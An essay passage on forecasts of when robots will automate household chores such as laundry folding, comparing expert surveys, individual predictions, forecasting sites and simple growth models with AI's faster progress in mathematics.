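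By December 2026, no robot had publicly met the laundry milestone. The main problem is now speed rather than quality, at least for simple garments. Dyna's robot folded about 40 shirts an hour, or one every 90 seconds. If a shop assistant takes 15 seconds, which seems a fair guess for someone who folds shirts all day, the robot would have to become six times faster. The 2016 forecast was at least four years too early. The date forecast in 2019 has also passed, but only by months, and those researchers gave a one in four chance that the milestone would take until late 2028 or longer.

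AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Some laboratory might already be able to build a shop-speed folding machine within a year, in which case the milestone has been met but nobody can tell. Under this definition, the 2016 and 2023 forecasts are almost impossible to refute. The 2019 wording is better for scoring forecasts because it requires a public result.

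The forecast date for laundry has also kept moving later. It was 5.6 years away in 2016, a little over six in 2019 and about five in 2022. Five researchers answered the laundry question in both 2016 and 2019, and as a group they moved their date about five years later, although little more than three years had passed. Alexander suspects that people choose a number of years that sounds right for a fairly hard problem instead of working out a date. If so, "five years away" meant roughly "hard but not hopeless", and the exact year is not very informative.

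### Mathematics overtook the laundry

The researchers were wrong about laundry by a few years. They were wrong about mathematics by decades.

In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked researchers when AI would be able to solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without further human input. The researchers gave this an even chance of happening within 27 years, by 2050, the longest forecast for any task on the list. Proving publishable theorems was next, at 22 years. The forecast for installing the electrical wiring in a new house was 17 years.

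Both mathematical milestones arrived in 2026. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, when no single year had produced more than four. The year's AI-assisted proofs included one of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem. AI also found answers that people hadn't thought to look for. Many researchers expected the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how quickly the work grows as the matrices get bigger, to be 2. OpenAI's proof showed that it is 9/4, as Andreas Maier explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026).

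| Task | Forecast made in 2023 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry like a shop assistant | By 2033 | Not yet shown at full speed |
| Wire a new house | 2040 | Not yet |
| Prove publishable theorems | 2045 | Done, about 19 years early |
| Solve a long-standing open problem | 2050 | Done, about 24 years early |

In 2016 the researchers expected laundry folding to be automated 38 years before publishable theorems, but it came after them. Most of this error was about mathematics. If they had predicted the date for theorems correctly and still expected robots to fold laundry in 2022, they would have had the order wrong by only about four years. People who now call robotics a disappointment are partly comparing it with the automation of mental work, which went much faster than almost any expert predicted.

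In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the 2025 journal version of the survey report, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks from 2016 with more recent ones. Fifteen had moved later and three earlier. Judging from Alexander's figures, the three were almost certainly publishable theorems, the Putnam mathematics competition and writing a bestselling novel. The surveyed researchers had moved in the right direction on mathematics, but in 2023 they still thought wiring a house would be easier for AI than either kind of mathematics.

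### Which job did researchers expect to be last?

Respondents to the 2023 survey also suggested occupations they expected to be among the last to become fully automatable. The five most common groups, none of which includes cleaning, were computing and mathematics (91 suggestions), the natural and social sciences (77), healthcare practitioners and technicians (56), management (49), and arts, sport and media (39).

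After the results in mathematics, this looks like a poor guess, although proving theorems is only part of a mathematician's job, and people may go on choosing the problems for some time. The answers also call for caution because the respondents were computer scientists, who know how difficult their own work is and may have little experience of manual jobs. Just before this question, the survey had asked them when the job of AI researcher would be automated, which may have influenced their answers. A decent argument for the answer is that if people are still needed to automate other jobs, their own jobs will be among the last to be automated. But this argument fails if AI can do research before robots are dexterous.

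Another result suggests that many respondents weren't thinking about physical work. They gave a 50% chance that machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but for every *occupation* the date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so a gap of 69 years makes little sense. Grace and colleagues don't know the reason, but one possibility they mention is that people think of physical manipulation when they imagine an occupation and forget it when they imagine a task. If that is right, the much-quoted 2047 date is partly a forecast for mental work.

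Roboticists and other AI experts gave similar forecasts of when machines will match people at most jobs in a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh, which Grace and colleagues cite in their paper from the same year. The roboticists' median date was 2065, compared with 2061 for the other experts.

Alexander found almost no relationship between the order in which the 2022 respondents expected AI to reach the milestones and the order in which it reached them, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2. They expected AI to master the video game Angry Birds first, but it had not done so when he wrote. He calculated the correlation when AI had reached only about nine milestones, but the mathematics results since then have hardly improved the respondents' record. Expert surveys are therefore a bad basis for claims about which work will be automated last, including the claim that it will be housework.

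### Individual forecasts and forecasting sites

Benjie Holson, who works on robots and designed the household tasks that they completed much sooner than he expected, used to think capable household robots were at least 15 years away. He now says they are at least six years away, which means 2032 or later if counted from 2026. Because this is a minimum, we can't tell from it which year he thinks is most likely.

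Rodney Brooks also prefers to predict the earliest date something could happen. At the start of 2018, he predicted that dexterous robot hands would not be generally available before 2030, and he hoped to see them by 2040. For a robot that could get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter, he expected a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035. Figure's tests in 30 unfamiliar homes in 2026 come close to that demonstration, though its published results don't establish that its robot can cope with almost any home. Brooks's 2025 forecast also suggests that humanoids won't be profitable until after 2035.

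So far nothing has clearly arrived before one of Brooks's dates. That is a better record than the optimists have, but a prediction of "not before 2035" can't be wrong in 2026 unless progress is extraordinarily fast. His reasoning has held up less well than his dates, since robots have managed some of the tasks he thought required a sense of touch. At the other extreme, Tau's chief executive plans to phase out remote operators by 2029. He knows his own robots well, but he has a commercial interest in being optimistic about them.

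Forecasting sites are an alternative to asking individuals. Alexander describes Metaculus, which combines predictions from thousands of people and gives more weight to those with good records. He cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat a simple statistical rule by 1.25 points on all the questions and by 0.88 on those about AI, so they were useful, though somewhat less so for AI. Alexander calls the AI improvement about half as big, but 0.88 is 70 per cent of 1.25.

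Its headline forecasts for "general AI" are harder to apply to housework. The more demanding of the two questions Alexander discusses requires one system to answer expert questions, pass programming interviews and assemble a Lego set. AI is already very good at the first two, so the date may depend mainly on when a robot can assemble the Lego set. Anyone who treats such a forecast as the date when mental work will be automated, and then adds a delay for robotics, could be counting that delay twice.

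A trend may be more informative than an opinion. In the simulated BEHAVIOR contest, the winner's full success rate roughly quadrupled between 2025 and 2026. It can't go on quadrupling, so it is better to extrapolate the odds, meaning the percentage of successes divided by the percentage of failures:

12.4 ÷ 87.6 ≈ 0.14 in 2025, and 48.2 ÷ 51.8 ≈ 0.93 in 2026

The winner's odds of success grew by a factor of about 6.6 in a year. If they kept growing at that rate, the winner would reach 90 per cent success in a little over a year and 99 per cent in about two and a half years, in 2029. Two contests are very weak evidence of a trend, and the tasks changed between them. The robot also works in a simulated house where everything resets and nothing wears out. The result is best treated as an optimistic date for getting the software right. It is earlier than Holson's minimum and much earlier than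 Brooks's.

### Will AI speed up robotics?

The forecasts above mostly assume that people will do the robotics research. AI systems already write much of the code at leading laboratories and prove theorems that experts couldn't. If they also take over robotics research, chores might be automated soon after mental work.

In 2023, AI Impacts asked 299 researchers about a general version of this idea, that if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. Twenty-nine per cent thought the argument was likely to be right, 47 per cent thought it unlikely, and the rest said the chances were about even. A related question asked about a dramatic speed-up after machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The typical answer was a 20 per cent chance within two years and 80 per cent within thirty. These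 answers don't help predict when chores will be automated, because the question assumes machines can already do them.

In the same survey, Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade if various inputs had been halved. The researchers thought that a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress most, and that less research effort or less algorithmic progress would have slowed it least. If they are right, adding a million artificial researchers might achieve less than one would hope. However, many respondents answered 0 or 100 per cent, which suggests that some misunderstood the question, and halving a human workforce is very different from multiplying it by a thousand.

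A simple formula helps to locate the disagreement. Suppose that a good household robot needs S more years of work that AI can speed up, such as writing software and analysing failures, and P years of physical work that it can't. If AI makes the first kind k times faster, and the two kinds of work have to follow each other, the total is

S / k + P

If the robot needed six years of research that AI could speed up and four years of work that it couldn't, it would take ten years to develop without AI's help. If AI made the research ten times faster, the total would fall to 4.6 years. Making the research a hundred times faster would save only about another six months, because the other four years of work would remain.

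There are good reasons to think AI can reduce P as well. Much of the physical work in robotics is done to gather information, and a better learning method needs less information. FoldNet++ showed that simulated practice can teach a robot to fold real T-shirts. AI could write many more such simulations, for zips, bin bags and fitted sheets, and use each failure to work out what the simulation got wrong. Language models can also make up for skills a robot lacks, as GPT-6 Astra did on some of the hardest BEHAVIOR tasks, though much too slowly for a real kitchen. The need for better hardware may also be less of a constraint than it seems, since people can already clean a bathroom by controlling today's robots.

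Some testing goes faster with more machines. One machine would take 60 days to wash the 3,000 dishes needed to check a robot's breakage rate, but 60 machines could wash them in a day.

However, testing whether a robot's fingers will wear out within three years of use at two hours a day takes three months, even if the test never stops. Testing sixty robots at once would find more faults, but no sooner. If engineers had to test five designs in turn to get the fingers right, the tests alone would take 15 months. AI could suggest better designs and perhaps predict which would fail, so that fewer needed a full test, but it couldn't shorten the full test itself. Safety around small children raises a similar problem, because dangerous accidents should be rare, and measuring how often they happen takes many hours in many homes.

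All this delays a good product by a few years at most. Factories could delay widespread use for longer. Suppose that production starts at 10,000 robots a year, the planned first-year capacity of 1X's factory in California, and doubles every year. After n years, the total number built is

10,000 × (2ⁿ − 1)

The United States has about 130 million households. Putting a robot in a tenth of them would take 13 million robots, which the formula gives as just over ten years of production. Starting with ten such factories would reduce this to seven years. Starting with one factory but tripling production every year would also take about seven years.

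Dexterous robots could eventually speed up their own production by working in the factories that make them. This is one of the more convincing routes to very fast adoption, but it also implies that early robots would earn more from other work than from folding laundry. A company with 10,000 capable robots would probably put them on production lines that run all day rather than in flats that need an hour or two of tidying. Households might therefore wait several years for a robot that engineers already knew how to build.
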